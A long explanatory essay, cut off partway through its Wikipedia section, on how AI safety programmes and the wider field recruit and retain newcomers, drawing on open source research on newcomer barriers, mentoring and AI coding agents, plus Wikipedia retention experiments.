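# Keeping volunteers and newcomers in AI safety: what open source, charities and the field's own programmes show

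## How people enter AI safety, and how retention is measured

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the possibility of people losing control of them. The technical side includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) and evaluations that test models for dangerous abilities. The non-technical side is mostly law, government policy and advocacy. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time in the field in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025.

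Public interest in AI explains part of that growth. 80,000 Hours gives much of the credit to fieldbuilding, work that increases the number and ability of people in a field rather than doing its research. Fieldbuilders run courses, camps and fellowships, and they usually know how many people took part. It is harder to find out how many stayed, because there is no complete register of the workforce and programmes use the same few terms for percentages that measure different things.

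### The ways in

A newcomer is someone between first contact with a field and their first few accepted contributions. The easiest place to start is a volunteer project, where people work unpaid on things like open research code or a public website that answers questions about AI risk. Some employers recruit from the volunteers they know. One organiser, commenting on Kairos and Constellation's *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), wrote that their group found many of its best people "by watching which volunteers got things done and stealing them".

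Open courses involve some reading and discussion each week and turn few people away. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021.

In part-time research camps, newcomers join a small team under a mentor for a few months, alongside a job or a degree. The main examples are AI Safety Camp and SPAR, which belongs to Kairos, an organisation that builds training programmes for the field. Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for SPAR's mid-2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

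A fellowship is a fixed-term research placement, usually with a mentor and a stipend. MATS (2026), one of the best known, offered a ten-week placement in autumn 2026 that provided $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, and also covered housing, meals and travel. MATS now runs three cohorts a year.

People also enter AI safety by applying directly for jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to move in from other fields and seven with people on the hiring side. Interviewees described one organisation that received 670 applications for one special-projects post, and an eight-stage hiring process that took eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so frustrated applicants are probably over-represented, but the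 figure of 670 came from the employer.

For researchers, these routes form a rough sequence. Kairos and Constellation, which both run programmes for people entering the field, describe the standard path as a BlueDot course, then ARENA (a bootcamp in the engineering skills that alignment research needs), then SPAR, then MATS, then a junior research post. They see no comparable path for programme managers, operations staff and other generalists. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts the fellowships into a grid by how ready an applicant should be and by track (technical, policy or generalist), though the placings are impressionistic. One person may go through several of these programmes before getting a job, so adding up places across programmes can count the same person more than once.

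### How big the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed headcount. Its author listed the organisations working on AI safety and used team pages, LinkedIn and published output to estimate the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two half-time people count as one. The estimate for 2025 was about 1,100 FTEs, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400.

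There are good reasons to think 1,100 is too low. The list leaves out people who do safety research in university departments or companies that don't use the label. A reader noticed that the author's figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and inferred that the current figure might be an undercount by a factor of 50–100%. (The author replied that some of the revision came from a simpler model, which credits each organisation with its present staff in every year since its founding. That model inflates the early years, so the growth rates fitted to it, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical, may well be too low.)

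The list's figures for the big AI companies are also weak. It has OpenAI at 25 FTEs, 15 technical and 10 in governance. Olson (2026) made her own rough count for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She put OpenAI at around 200 and four leading companies together at about 373, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column. People disagree about what counts as safety work, but the gap between 25 and 200 is large for a single company.

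80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had only 1,100 people, almost everyone in it would have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe.

The only figures for 2026 are informed guesses. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* gives "a few thousand people" working on major AI risks, not all of them on loss of control, and Kairos and Constellation give a few thousand researchers plus a few hundred people in other roles. Benjamin Todd, asked about misalignment alone, was confident that the answer was thousands rather than tens of thousands. These people know one another's organisations and may be relying on the same impressions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be. I would still treat 1,100 as a minimum for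 2025 and Kidd's range as the best available guess for 2026.

Training has also grown. Kairos and Constellation project 2,000 to 2,500 places on about 20 research fellowships in 2026, and around 300 more on seven programmes for non-researchers. They use "fellowship" broadly, to include programmes such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR. The projection combines public and private information with extrapolation from data that ends in late 2024, so it is not a count of people who attended.

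The 2,000 places and 1,100 jobs measure different things, so they don't show that the field trains twice as many people a year as it employs. The jobs figure counts work under way at one moment, while the places figure is a total over twelve months. A place also involves less work than a year in a full-time job. If there were, say, 2,250 places, all full-time and ten weeks long, they would add up to about 430 years of work, and part-time places would add less. One person can also fill two places, for example by doing SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn.

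A year's programme places should be compared with that year's job openings, which are new posts plus replacements for people who left. Suppose, for illustration, that the field grows by 25% a year and loses 15% of its staff. A field of 1,100 people then has 440 openings a year, and a field of 3,000 has 1,200. Because the headcount is uncertain, so is any estimate of how many programme places there are for each opening.

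### Four rates, and what they are a share of

The *retention rate* is the share of a defined starting group still active after a stated time. The *attrition rate* is the share of active people who leave in a stated period, usually a year. The *conversion rate* is the share of a programme's participants who go on to work in the field. *Counterfactual conversion* is the share of participants who go on to work in the field and would not have done so without the programme.

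Each of these is a fraction, and most of the confusion comes from the denominator. In an invented programme, 1,000 people apply, 100 start and 80 finish. A year later, 30 of the 100 work in AI safety, of whom 28 finished and two dropped out. The organisers survey the finishers, and 24 of the 40 who reply say they work in the field.

| Denominator | People | Working in the field after a year | "Conversion rate" |
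|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Starters | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Finishers | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Survey respondents | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The programme is the same in every row. For most purposes, the conversion rate should be calculated from starters, because it should include people who drop out. The rate among applicants mostly measures popularity. If applications rise two and a half times, as SPAR's did in six months, that rate falls even if the programme does as well as before. It also omits any jobs that the 900 rejected applicants found anyway.

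The 60% figure needs the most care. In this example, 24 of the 28 finishers with jobs in the field answered the survey, but only 16 of the 52 without did. This is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by who answered (or, in other cases, who was admitted) rather than by the programme. People with good news are often more willing to report it, and people who have left may no longer read the emails.

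Readers can't tell from the published result how large the bias is, but they can work out how large it could be. If none of the 40 finishers who didn't respond works in the field, the true rate among finishers is 24 out of 80, or 30%. If all of them do, it is 64 out of 80, or 80%. With a 50% response rate, the survey therefore establishes only that the rate is between 30% and 80%, unless there is separate evidence about those who didn't respond. A higher response rate would narrow this range, but a larger programme with the same response rate would not.

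This problem is worse for opt-in registers. 80,000 Hours' *Fill out this census* invites everyone interested in reducing AI risk to submit their details, which it passes to organisations that are hiring. This is a sensible way to match people with jobs, but it will attract people who want to be found, and someone who has given up on the field has little reason to fill it in.

Programmes report their outcomes in different ways. Anthropic, the AI company, states that over 35% of its past fellows went on to join it full-time. This figure has a clear denominator, past fellows, but counts only those who joined Anthropic, so the share who joined the field as a whole must be higher. Kairos found around 80 past participants in its programmes working full-time at core AI safety organisations. It searched for participants with an AI agent and checked each match by hand, which avoids the problem of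 non-response but can miss people who leave little trace online. Kairos does not say how many participants it searched for, so the 80 can't be turned into a rate.

Counterfactual conversion is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a person would have done without the course. BlueDot has reached 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them are in full-time roles, a raw conversion rate of about 14%. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field, which gives the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or roughly 1.4% of the people reached. That would still be a lot for a staff of seven, but the 10% is an assumption chosen to look cautious, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

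Kidd objects to judging MATS by conversion at all. Many of its fellows had already decided to work on AI safety, and some had done research in it, so the programme's main aim is to get them to useful work sooner, with a mentor they would otherwise have struggled to find. He thinks they should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that somebody answers their emails. I think this is fair for a programme that people join late in their path into the field, but it means that a high share of alumni working in the field is little evidence of what the programme added.

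Conversion also doesn't measure whether people stay. If 21 of the 30 people in the invented cohort still work in AI safety two years later, their two-year retention rate is 70%, an average attrition of about 16% a year. Retention in a project is different from retention in the field. When a volunteer leaves a project for a paid safety job, the field benefits even though the project loses a volunteer, so a project that is good at launching careers can have a very low retention rate.

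### What leaving does to growth

A simple equation connects these rates to the size of the field. Let N be this year's workforce, a the yearly attrition rate, E the number of people who finish a programme in a year, and c the share of them who convert. Then

next year's workforce = (1 − a)N + cE

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let N = 1,000, E = 2,000, c = 10% and a = 15%. Of the 1,000 people at work, 850 remain, and the programmes add 200. The new total is 1,050, so the field has grown by 5%.

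Halving attrition to 7.5% keeps another 75 people and lifts growth to 12.5%. Raising conversion from 10% to 13.75% brings in another 75, so it has the same effect in the first year.

After that the two changes have different effects. The workforce stops growing when departures equal arrivals (aN = cE), so its long-run size is cE/a, or 1,333 people with the original numbers. Higher conversion raises this to 1,833, while halved attrition doubles it to 2,667, because everyone who joins then stays twice as long on average. The difference grows slowly. After five years the field has about 1,460 people with the higher conversion rate and 1,540 with the lower attrition rate. Anyone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive therefore has little reason to prefer one to the other on this ground.

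The equation also shows when each lever is the stronger one. Cutting attrition by one percentage point saves 1% of N, and raising conversion by one point adds 1% of E. With 1,000 workers and 2,000 finishers, a point of conversion is worth twice as much as a point of attrition. With 3,000 workers, near the middle of Kidd's range, the point of attrition is worth more. So part of the disagreement about whether to recruit or to retain could come down to a headcount that nobody has done properly. (What a point costs to gain is a separate matter.)

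The model needs a separate term for people who get jobs without going through any programme. E should count each person once, however many fellowships they complete. The value of c is also unlikely to stay constant as E grows, because a conversion requires a vacancy and usually someone to supervise the new hire. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS found that senior supervisors were in short supply.

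Using a single attrition rate is probably the most misleading simplification, because in most organisations and communities the risk of leaving is highest at the start and falls as people settle in. Kidd mentions a "high drop-out rate" on the way to becoming a researcher but gives no number. If 200 of the 1,000 workers are in their first year and leave at a rate of 35%, while the other 800 leave at 10%, then 70 newcomers and 80 established people leave, and the average is still 15%. If the field takes on 400 newcomers instead of 200, alongside the same 800 established people, the average rises to 18%, although nobody has become more likely to leave. A growing field can therefore seem to be getting worse at keeping people only because a larger share of them are new.

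Averages also give wrong predictions when people extrapolate from them. With those rates, 65 of every 100 people who join are still there after one year and about 43 after five. Someone who saw only the first year and assumed that 35% would leave every year would predict 12 after five years. Someone who applied the 15% average from the start would come close at five years, but would expect 85 people after the first year and so miss the period when most of the avoidable losses happen. A retention figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the people it covers had already been there.

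## Open source newcomers: what stops them and who stays

Open source software has code that anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. Many projects depend on volunteers, and most of their work leaves a public record with a name and a date. This makes open source good for studying people who leave early, because researchers can see who asked one question or sent in one change and never came back. A training programme that surveys its past participants has often lost touch with such people.

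### From finding a task to an accepted change

Someone who wants to contribute usually starts at the project's issue tracker, a public list of bugs and requested features. They pick a task, download the code and get the program running on their own computer, which can require installing a lot of other software. Then they find the relevant code, change it, and submit the result as a *pull request* (the older word is "patch"). A maintainer, a person who reviews contributions and keeps the project running, reads it and often asks for revisions. Once satisfied, the maintainer merges the change into the shared code.

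Igor Steinmacher, Marco Gerosa and several co-authors have catalogued what goes wrong along the way. Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers*, began with what others had published. They retrieved 291 papers from four digital libraries, found 42 more by following up authors and references, and kept 20 that had real evidence about newcomers writing code. From these they drew 15 barriers and sorted them into five groups: social contact with the project's members, what the newcomer already knows, where to begin, the state of the documentation, and technical obstacles. (Steinmacher, Silva and Gerosa, in *Barriers Faced by Newcomers to Open Source Projects*, had kept 21 papers in an earlier version, so both numbers turn up in later work.)

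The evidence under some of these headings is thin. Twelve of the 20 studies looked at three projects or fewer, and most of the projects were large and old. The barrier "unclear code comments" rests on a remark by one student. Social barriers appear in the most studies (12 of the 20 according to the body of the paper, 15 according to its abstract), but this doesn't mean that they stop the most people. Many of the researchers worked from mailing-list archives, which record conversations and contain very little about people who failed to get the program running and told nobody.

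*Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) added evidence from people who had tried to contribute: feedback from nine students who had contributed to a project for a course, 24 answers to an open question sent to nine projects, and interviews with 36 developers from 14 projects. The researchers combined this evidence with the review to build a model of 58 barriers. Thirteen are social, meaning that they arise between the newcomer and the existing community, and 45 are technical.

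*Understanding and Supporting the Choice of an Appropriate Task to Start With*, by Steinmacher, Conte and Gerosa, gives the number of barriers in each category, and 26 of the barriers fit a particular step.

| Step | Typical trouble | Barriers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a task | No way to tell which tasks are easy, current or important | 6 |
| Set up the code | The program won't build on the newcomer's computer | 4 |
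| Understand and change the code | The structure is hard to follow | 8 |
| Submit the change | Trouble with the procedure for sending changes in | 4 |
| Wait for an answer and revise | No reply, or one that is late, rude or too advanced to use | 4 |

The rest can come up at any step. Ten concern documentation, 14 the newcomer's own behaviour or technical background, five the search for a mentor or some other guide to the project, and two cultural differences. (The published counts add up to 57, one short of the total.)

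Trouble finding a task came up in 12 of the interviews. Newcomers described a long list of issues with no indication of how hard each one was, what skills it needed or whether anybody still wanted it done. One who gave up said, "I really didn't know which one to pick". Experienced members had seen newcomers choose sensible but huge tasks and expect to finish them in a few days.

Projects often deliberately leave newcomers to find their own work. A study by von Krogh and colleagues, included in the Steinmacher and colleagues review, looked at Freenet, a file-sharing network. Members encouraged new people to look for a part of the software that suited their skills in 56.7% of cases, and both encouraged them and gave them a specific task in only 16.7%. A volunteer project in AI safety that asks people to "get in touch if you'd like to help" puts them in much the same position.

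### What interviews can and can't establish

Interviews can show that a barrier exists and how it works, but they are a poor way to measure how many people it drives off. Only six of the 36 developers had given up, while 16 had succeeded, 11 were established members and three were still trying. The researchers recruited mainly through mailing lists and forums, so they had little chance of reaching anyone who left without writing a message.

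The number of interviewees who named a barrier doesn't measure how much it matters. Five named finding a mentor and one named getting no answer at all, but that doesn't make the first barrier five times as important. The list of barriers also depends on who is asked. Experienced members complained about newcomers' poor English, shyness and unclear messages, while no newcomer mentioned their own communication as a problem.

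This matters because much of the advice given to newcomers, and to people who run programmes for them, comes from interviews and surveys. Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024), in *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, checked some of this advice against records. They extracted 15 recommendations on choosing, preparing and finishing a first task from 16 studies, ten of which relied on interviews or surveys alone. They devised a measure of whether a newcomer had followed each recommendation, then ran regressions on 1,155 projects on GitHub, the main site for open source code, and on five projects that use a different review system.

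Four recommendations were associated with better odds of getting a first change accepted in most settings. Four others were associated with worse odds in most projects, four had associations that varied by project, and the other three were inconclusive or impossible to test. For three recommendations, the association was also reversed between newcomers and people who already had work accepted, so a habit that helps someone get a first change accepted could hold them back later.

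These are correlations, and advice may look harmful because the least confident people are the ones who follow it. But the result is still a bad sign for any programme that fills its handbook with whatever experienced people recommend. It also concerns whether a newcomer's first change is accepted, not whether the newcomer stays.

The evidence on software meant to help newcomers has a similar gap. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (Santos, Felizardo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of these tools, most commonly systems that recommend a task, a project or a mentor. Researchers had tested them mainly in laboratory experiments, and many of the known barriers had no tool to address them.

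### Does a quick answer bring people back?

Slow replies are among the easiest barriers to fix, and several researchers have tried to measure their effect. Jensen and colleagues read the mailing lists of four projects and found that nearly 80% of newcomers' posts got a reply, and that a reply within 48 hours was associated with later participation. According to Steinmacher and colleagues, none of the newcomers who got no reply to their first question within 24 hours were still posting after the study period. On Freenet's mailing list, 29 people (10.5%) got no reply to their first post, and none of them posted again.

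Part of the correlation between getting no reply and leaving must come from which messages go unanswered, though nobody has worked out how much. An experienced developer told the interviewers that when he can't understand a post, he waits to see whether its author will make a better attempt. A vague question from someone who has put in little effort is therefore more likely to go unanswered, and that person was more likely to leave anyway.

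Other results, however, show little or no link between getting a reply and staying. In a case study of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, Steinmacher and co-authors found that newcomers who got no answer dropped out no more often than those who got one. On Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, people whose first post got a reply were only 12% more likely to post again.

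The oddest finding is that newcomers who got a very rapid first response had lower odds of staying, by 28% in Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and 39% in Gnome, a desktop for Linux. For someone who would otherwise have a 10% chance of staying, that means about 7.4% in Mozilla and 6.3% in Gnome. Zhou and Mockus reported this in a paper that preceded their *Who Will Stay in the FLOSS Community?* (2015), which used both projects' issue trackers to model how newcomers' early involvement and surroundings affect their odds of becoming long-term contributors ("FLOSS" is another name for open source).

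Zhou and Mockus treat a very fast response as a sign of low attention, perhaps because closing a report as a duplicate takes seconds, while engaging with it takes longer. If so, the speed of a reply partly reflects whether anybody thought about the report, and a project that sent everyone instant automatic thanks would gain little from it.

All these figures concern replies to messages and bug reports rather than reviews of submitted code. A slow review could well be more discouraging, because the newcomer has already done the work. For a small project, replying thoughtfully within two days still seems a sensible rule, since the evidence tends to support it and it takes little effort. In a large project, it takes time from maintainers who already have too little.

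### Early activity and social ties

In their earlier paper, Zhou and Mockus also found that newcomers were more likely to become long-term contributors when the group they worked among was productive and closely connected. Later researchers have tried to predict on a larger scale who will stay. *A Large Scale Study of Long-Time Contributor Prediction for GitHub Projects* covers 917 popular projects and 75,046 contributors, and identifies long-time contributors by the interval between their first and last commits (a commit is a saved change to the code). This definition can group someone who makes two small fixes three years apart with someone who contributes every week.

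Predicting which newcomers will stay helps a maintainer with an hour to spare decide which of ten newcomers to spend it on. But getting newcomers to copy the behaviour of those who stayed won't necessarily make them stay. Keen people do more in their first month and also stay longer, and requiring everyone to make five contributions in that month would not make them keener.

Qiu, Nolte and colleagues give the fullest account of social ties in *Going Farther Together*. They followed 58,091 GitHub contributors from 2008 to 2016 in three-month windows. About half were women, according to a classifier that guesses gender from names. They counted a contributor as gone after 12 months without a commit to any open source project, so switching projects did not count as leaving. For each window, they calculated how much the members of a contributor's team had worked together before.

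One model covered people who left in their first three months, and another covered those who left later. A one-unit rise in the familiarity score was associated with 16% lower odds of leaving early and a 21% lower rate of leaving later. For a second score, based on groups of three or more who had previously worked together, the reductions were 15% and 14%. People also stayed longer in teams whose members knew a wider variety of programming languages. Women had 27% higher odds than men of leaving early and a 32% higher rate of leaving later, and the gap was larger in teams that knew less varied languages.

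It's hard to judge how large these percentages are, because each is for one unit of an artificial index, and it's unclear what a project would have to do to gain a unit. A better guide to a variable's importance is how much worse the model fits without it. In the early model, that statistic is about 5 for team familiarity and 31 for the groups of three or more, compared with 1,635 for the number of commits a person has already made. Social ties seem to help with prediction, but a person's own activity helps far more.

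The published text and table disagree on whether it helps to start among other newcomers, which matters for any programme with cohorts. The text says that a high share of newcomers is associated with more people leaving after the first three months, but the coefficient in the table, 0.78, means that it is associated with fewer people leaving.

Qiu and colleagues also excluded 9,269 people who returned after being inactive for a year or more. The definition would otherwise have counted them as having left. Anyone who measures retention in a volunteer community with a fixed cut-off will have to deal with people who leave and come back, especially where they take time away for exams, a new job or a baby.

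The team also surveyed contributors about why they stop. Of 1,000 people invited, 107 replied and 88 gave usable answers. The 23 of those who had stopped contributing mainly cited lack of time and no longer needing the software. With so few leavers and an 11% response rate, this is weak evidence, but these reasons differ from the 58 barriers, such as bad documentation and rude replies, that can keep newcomers out. People who get in may later leave because their lives change, and better documentation won't do much to prevent that.

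None of this shows that social ties cause people to stay. Someone who intends to stay has more reason to get to know people, and friends may join a project together because they already share an interest in it. To tell these explanations apart, a project would have to give extra contact to a randomly chosen group of newcomers. Wikipedia has tested several kinds of help for new editors this way.

### Beginner tasks and mentoring

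Many projects label some issues "good first issue" to help newcomers find tasks that are small enough to begin with and that somebody wants done. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, studied what happens after tasks are labelled, using 48,402 completed or closed beginner tasks from 947 projects. Even in these projects, which used the label most and had at least 30 such tasks each, beginner tasks made up only about 1.3% of all issues.

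Mentoring in this study typically means one expert making two comments on a task, and about 70% of the tasks had a comment from an expert. An expert is anyone among the top 20% of a project's contributors over the previous year, and a newcomer is anyone with fewer than three commits. When an expert answered a newcomer, half the answers came within 8.5 hours and three-quarters within about four days, but one in ten took more than 56 days. Because the sample leaves out unfinished tasks and projects that rarely use the label, newcomers elsewhere probably wait longer.

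Tan and colleagues also mapped who helped whom in a random sample of 275 projects. In 36%, several experts shared the work and often helped the same newcomers. In nearly 30%, one expert did almost all of it. Those were mostly small, young projects, and they risk losing all their support for newcomers when that person gets tired or changes jobs.

The main result challenges the case for mentoring. When experts were involved, newcomers were more likely to complete a contribution but less likely to stay. Tan and colleagues infer that who stays depends mainly on newcomers' own ability and willingness.

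Expert help may be linked to lower retention because experts step in when newcomers are struggling, and people who struggle are more likely to leave. Help can also lower the retention rate while raising the number who stay. In an invented example, 100 newcomers try a task without help, 20 finish it and 10 of those contribute again. With help, 40 finish and 14 of those contribute again. Retention among finishers falls from 50% to 35%, but the project keeps four more contributors. The regressions can't separate these explanations from the possibility that mentoring makes people dependent and puts them off.

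A couple of comments on a first task is much less help than three months with a mentor, so this result is not good evidence against research fellowships. It does suggest that helping newcomers get started won't by itself keep them.

### Google Summer of Code

Google Summer of Code is much closer to a fellowship. Google pays students to spend a summer working on an open source project, and the project supplies a mentor and an agreed task. Students therefore don't have to find something to do, hope for a reply or fit the work around a job.

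The review by Steinmacher and colleagues also covers a study by Schilling and colleagues of students who worked over the summer on KDE, a large family of desktop software. Practical experience of software development was strongly associated with staying on, but years of academic education were not. Students whose previous dealings with the project suggested they already knew how the team coordinated its work also spent more time on it after the summer.

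These results are about which students stay, not what share of them do. They also can't show what the money and the mentor added, because all the students had won a place. A project could report good retention by accepting people who have already been contributing for a year, but this would mostly be a selection effect, since many of them would have stayed without the programme. Kidd raised the same problem with judging MATS by the share of its fellows who go on to work in the field.

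Selecting on past contributions may still be the right policy. A trial task takes few resources and lets applicants find out whether they like the work, and the KDE result suggests that mentors learn more from it than from a degree. But the results of programmes that select this way shouldn't count as evidence that paid placements turn outsiders into lasting contributors. Herraiz and colleagues found that hired developers usually integrate quickly, whereas volunteers tend to work their way in step by step. This doesn't show that paid placements lead to lasting contributions either, because it concerns how people join, and the harder question with a stipend is what they do when it ends.

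### When an AI can do the beginner's task

A good first issue is small, self-contained and clearly described, so it is also well suited to an AI coding agent. Agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex can complete a whole task, including running the code to check it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop (2026)* cites estimates that coding agent adoption has reached nearly 30% on GitHub overall and 76% among new projects.

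Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, followed beginner tasks in 37 of GitHub's most popular software projects from July 2021 to June 2025. The share of new issues labelled for beginners fell by 31%, from 0.91% before January 2024 to 0.63% afterwards. Newcomers' interest held steady, and they took up between 25% and 29% of the beginner tasks each year.

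But they had much less success. Maintainers merged 61.9% of newcomers' pull requests for these tasks in the year to June 2023, 48.5% the next year and 42.2% the year after. The sample is 1,117 pull requests over the four years. Some recent ones were still open when the researchers collected their data, but merging them all would raise the last year's rate to only 52.8%. A change in the kinds of task doesn't explain the fall either. Applying the last year's success rate for each kind of task to the mix of tasks from two years before changes the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

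Some of the evidence is consistent with AI being to blame. Newcomers' pull request descriptions became 57% longer over the period, with a jump in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The video downloader yt-dlp added spam protections in August 2024, and its beginner labels then became much rarer. Godot, a tool for making games, gave out no beginner labels for 17 months and changed its contribution rules during that time to deal with spam. If advertising easy tasks attracts many machine-written submissions, maintainers have an obvious reason to stop.

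But most of the 30 projects that used the labels showed no clear trend. Seven showed a decline and two an increase, and at least one of the seven, the web framework Next.js, had changed nothing in its published rules. The merge rate also did not fall for some months after descriptions got longer, and longer descriptions did no better or worse than short ones. Hoshikawa and colleagues call the link to AI anecdotal. They tracked only newcomers, so their data can't show whether established contributors also had a harder time, and their "newcomers" include experienced programmers who were new to that project. The data also end in June 2025, before much of the growth in coding agents. If AI does cause the fall, the figures for 2026 are probably worse.

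They advise newcomers to look for projects with active mentors because, they say, mentoring is the main driver of success. They cite Tan and colleagues for this, but that study found only a correlation, and for retention the correlation ran in the opposite direction.

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software (2026)* warns that AI agents could take over the introductory tasks through which projects train their future maintainers. Newcomers who still do these tasks, but with AI, may also learn less from them. The paper cites a randomised study of developers learning an unfamiliar Python library, in which those who had AI assistance later scored lower on comprehension and on finding bugs. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence than almost anything else about newcomers in open source, although the study measured learning and not whether anybody came back.

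A beginner task used to give the project a small fix and give a newcomer some practice and a reason to return. When an agent can supply the fix in minutes, a maintainer who leaves the task open for a newcomer spends time reviewing their work and gains only their training. Some maintainers will decide that the training is worth the time. Anyone who runs a volunteer AI safety project with a list of small coding jobs faces the same choice, and the short-term incentive is to give the list to an agent.

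*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* recommends that newcomers work out their own approach before asking for generated code, use AI feedback to improve their own work, and then perhaps do a follow-up task without AI. This would also help maintainers, who can now learn less about a newcomer from an accepted first change. *Developers and Generative AI (2026)* describes contributors who openly say they aren't sure what the AI-written code they submitted does, or that they don't know how to program at all. AI has let these people contribute to projects they once couldn't have, and a few may go on to learn the skills they lack. But the older findings on who stays treated early contributions as a sign of skill and effort, and nobody yet knows how well those contributions predict whether someone will stay when that person may have supplied only a prompt.

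## Wikipedia: experiments on keeping new editors

Wikipedia depends on volunteers much as open source software does. Almost anyone can edit it, the site keeps a dated record of every change, and most newcomers leave soon after they arrive. But Wikipedia has so many newcomers that researchers can welcome a randomly chosen group and compare it with a group that got no welcome. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in how keen they are, which avoids the problem that undermines most of the open source findings. Open source projects and AI safety programmes have rarely run such experiments.

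### Why the number of editors fell

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia (registered users who make at least five edits in a month) peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined for years. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether newcomers had got worse or were being treated worse. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and raters who couldn't see the dates judged each person's first edits. The share who were at least trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level.

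The reception of newcomers kept getting worse. Any editor can *revert* a change, which puts the article back as it was. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of well-meaning newcomers had work from their first editing session reverted by other editors. A year later, 18.2% did. Over the same year, the share of well-meaning newcomers still editing two to six months after they started fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

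Experienced editors had built software to protect articles from a flood of vandalism, but it also made contact with newcomers less personal. In 2010, when newcomers tried to discuss a revert, editors who had made it by hand replied 56% of the time, while users of Huggle, a tool for judging edits quickly, replied 7% of the time.

Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those reverted in their first session had about 40% lower odds of staying. But these reverts can't directly explain most of the fall in retention. The share of newcomers reverted this way rose by 12 percentage points, and roughly three-quarters of those extra people would have left anyway. Even if all of them left, retention would drop by only about three points, compared with the actual drop of 14. Deleted articles, later reverts and automated warnings could account for some of the rest. The half-yearly samples are also small,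 so the fall in retention is from about 21 people to nine. Halfaker and colleagues claim only that the community's reaction to its own growth caused the decline "at least in part", which the evidence supports reasonably well.

Researchers can vary the messages newcomers get after a revert, though they can hardly revert good edits at random to see who leaves. Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues tested different warning messages in *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic*. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) review earlier trials in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* and report that the best wording depended on why the newcomer had joined.

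### Being invited and taking part

Five trials tested ways to welcome or encourage newcomers. They differ a good deal in whom they covered.

| Offer | Wikipedia edition | Eligible newcomers | Group sizes (offer / no offer) | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to a help forum | English | Five or more edits within two days of registering, no serious warning | 11,674 / 3,092 | 6 months |
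| Invitation to a tutorial game | English | Edits that passed a basic check for good faith | 1,751 / 216 | 6 months |
| Welcome message | French | New accounts | 57,084 in total | 1 week |
| Award | German | Edits at least five days apart, with one still in place; organisers checked each person | 1,617 / 2,390 | 15 months |
| Homepage with suggested tasks | 27 editions, none of them English | Most new accounts registered on the website | 244,060 in total, split 80/20 | 6 months |

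Most of these offers are easy to ignore. Of the 1,751 people invited to play the tutorial game, only 386 (22%) played any of it. Researchers therefore distinguish two effects. The *invitation effect* is the difference in outcomes between everyone who got the offer, whether or not they took it up, and everyone who didn't. The *participation effect* is the activity's effect on people who took part because of the offer.

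Measuring the participation effect by comparing people who took part with people who didn't introduces selection bias, because keen people are more likely both to accept an invitation and to stay. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) points out that the first studies of the help forum had this flaw, because they compared visitors with invited people who had stayed away.

Random invitations allow a better estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the uninvited group stay, 11.1% of the invited group stay, and 22% of the invited group take part. If the invitation does nothing for people who ignore it, the whole difference of 1.1 points must come from the 22%. Then

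participation effect = invitation effect ÷ share who take part = 1.1 ÷ 0.22 = 5 percentage points

The calculation assumes that the invitation affects editing only by getting people to visit the forum. If a friendly note itself encourages people, it could keep someone editing who never visits, and the calculation would overstate the forum's effect. The invitation effect doesn't depend on this assumption, and it is the right figure for an organiser deciding whether to send invitations. The participation effect matters more to someone deciding whether to promote the activity more, since a useful activity with low take-up can have an invitation effect too small to detect.

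### The help forum and the welcome message

The Teahouse is a forum on the English Wikipedia where experienced editors give newcomers prompt and polite answers. A program called HostBot invites newcomers to it. On 71 days between October 2014 and January 2015, researchers randomly held back the invitation from 50 newcomers a day. They then checked whether newcomers, invited or not, had made at least one edit, and at least five, in each of three later periods.

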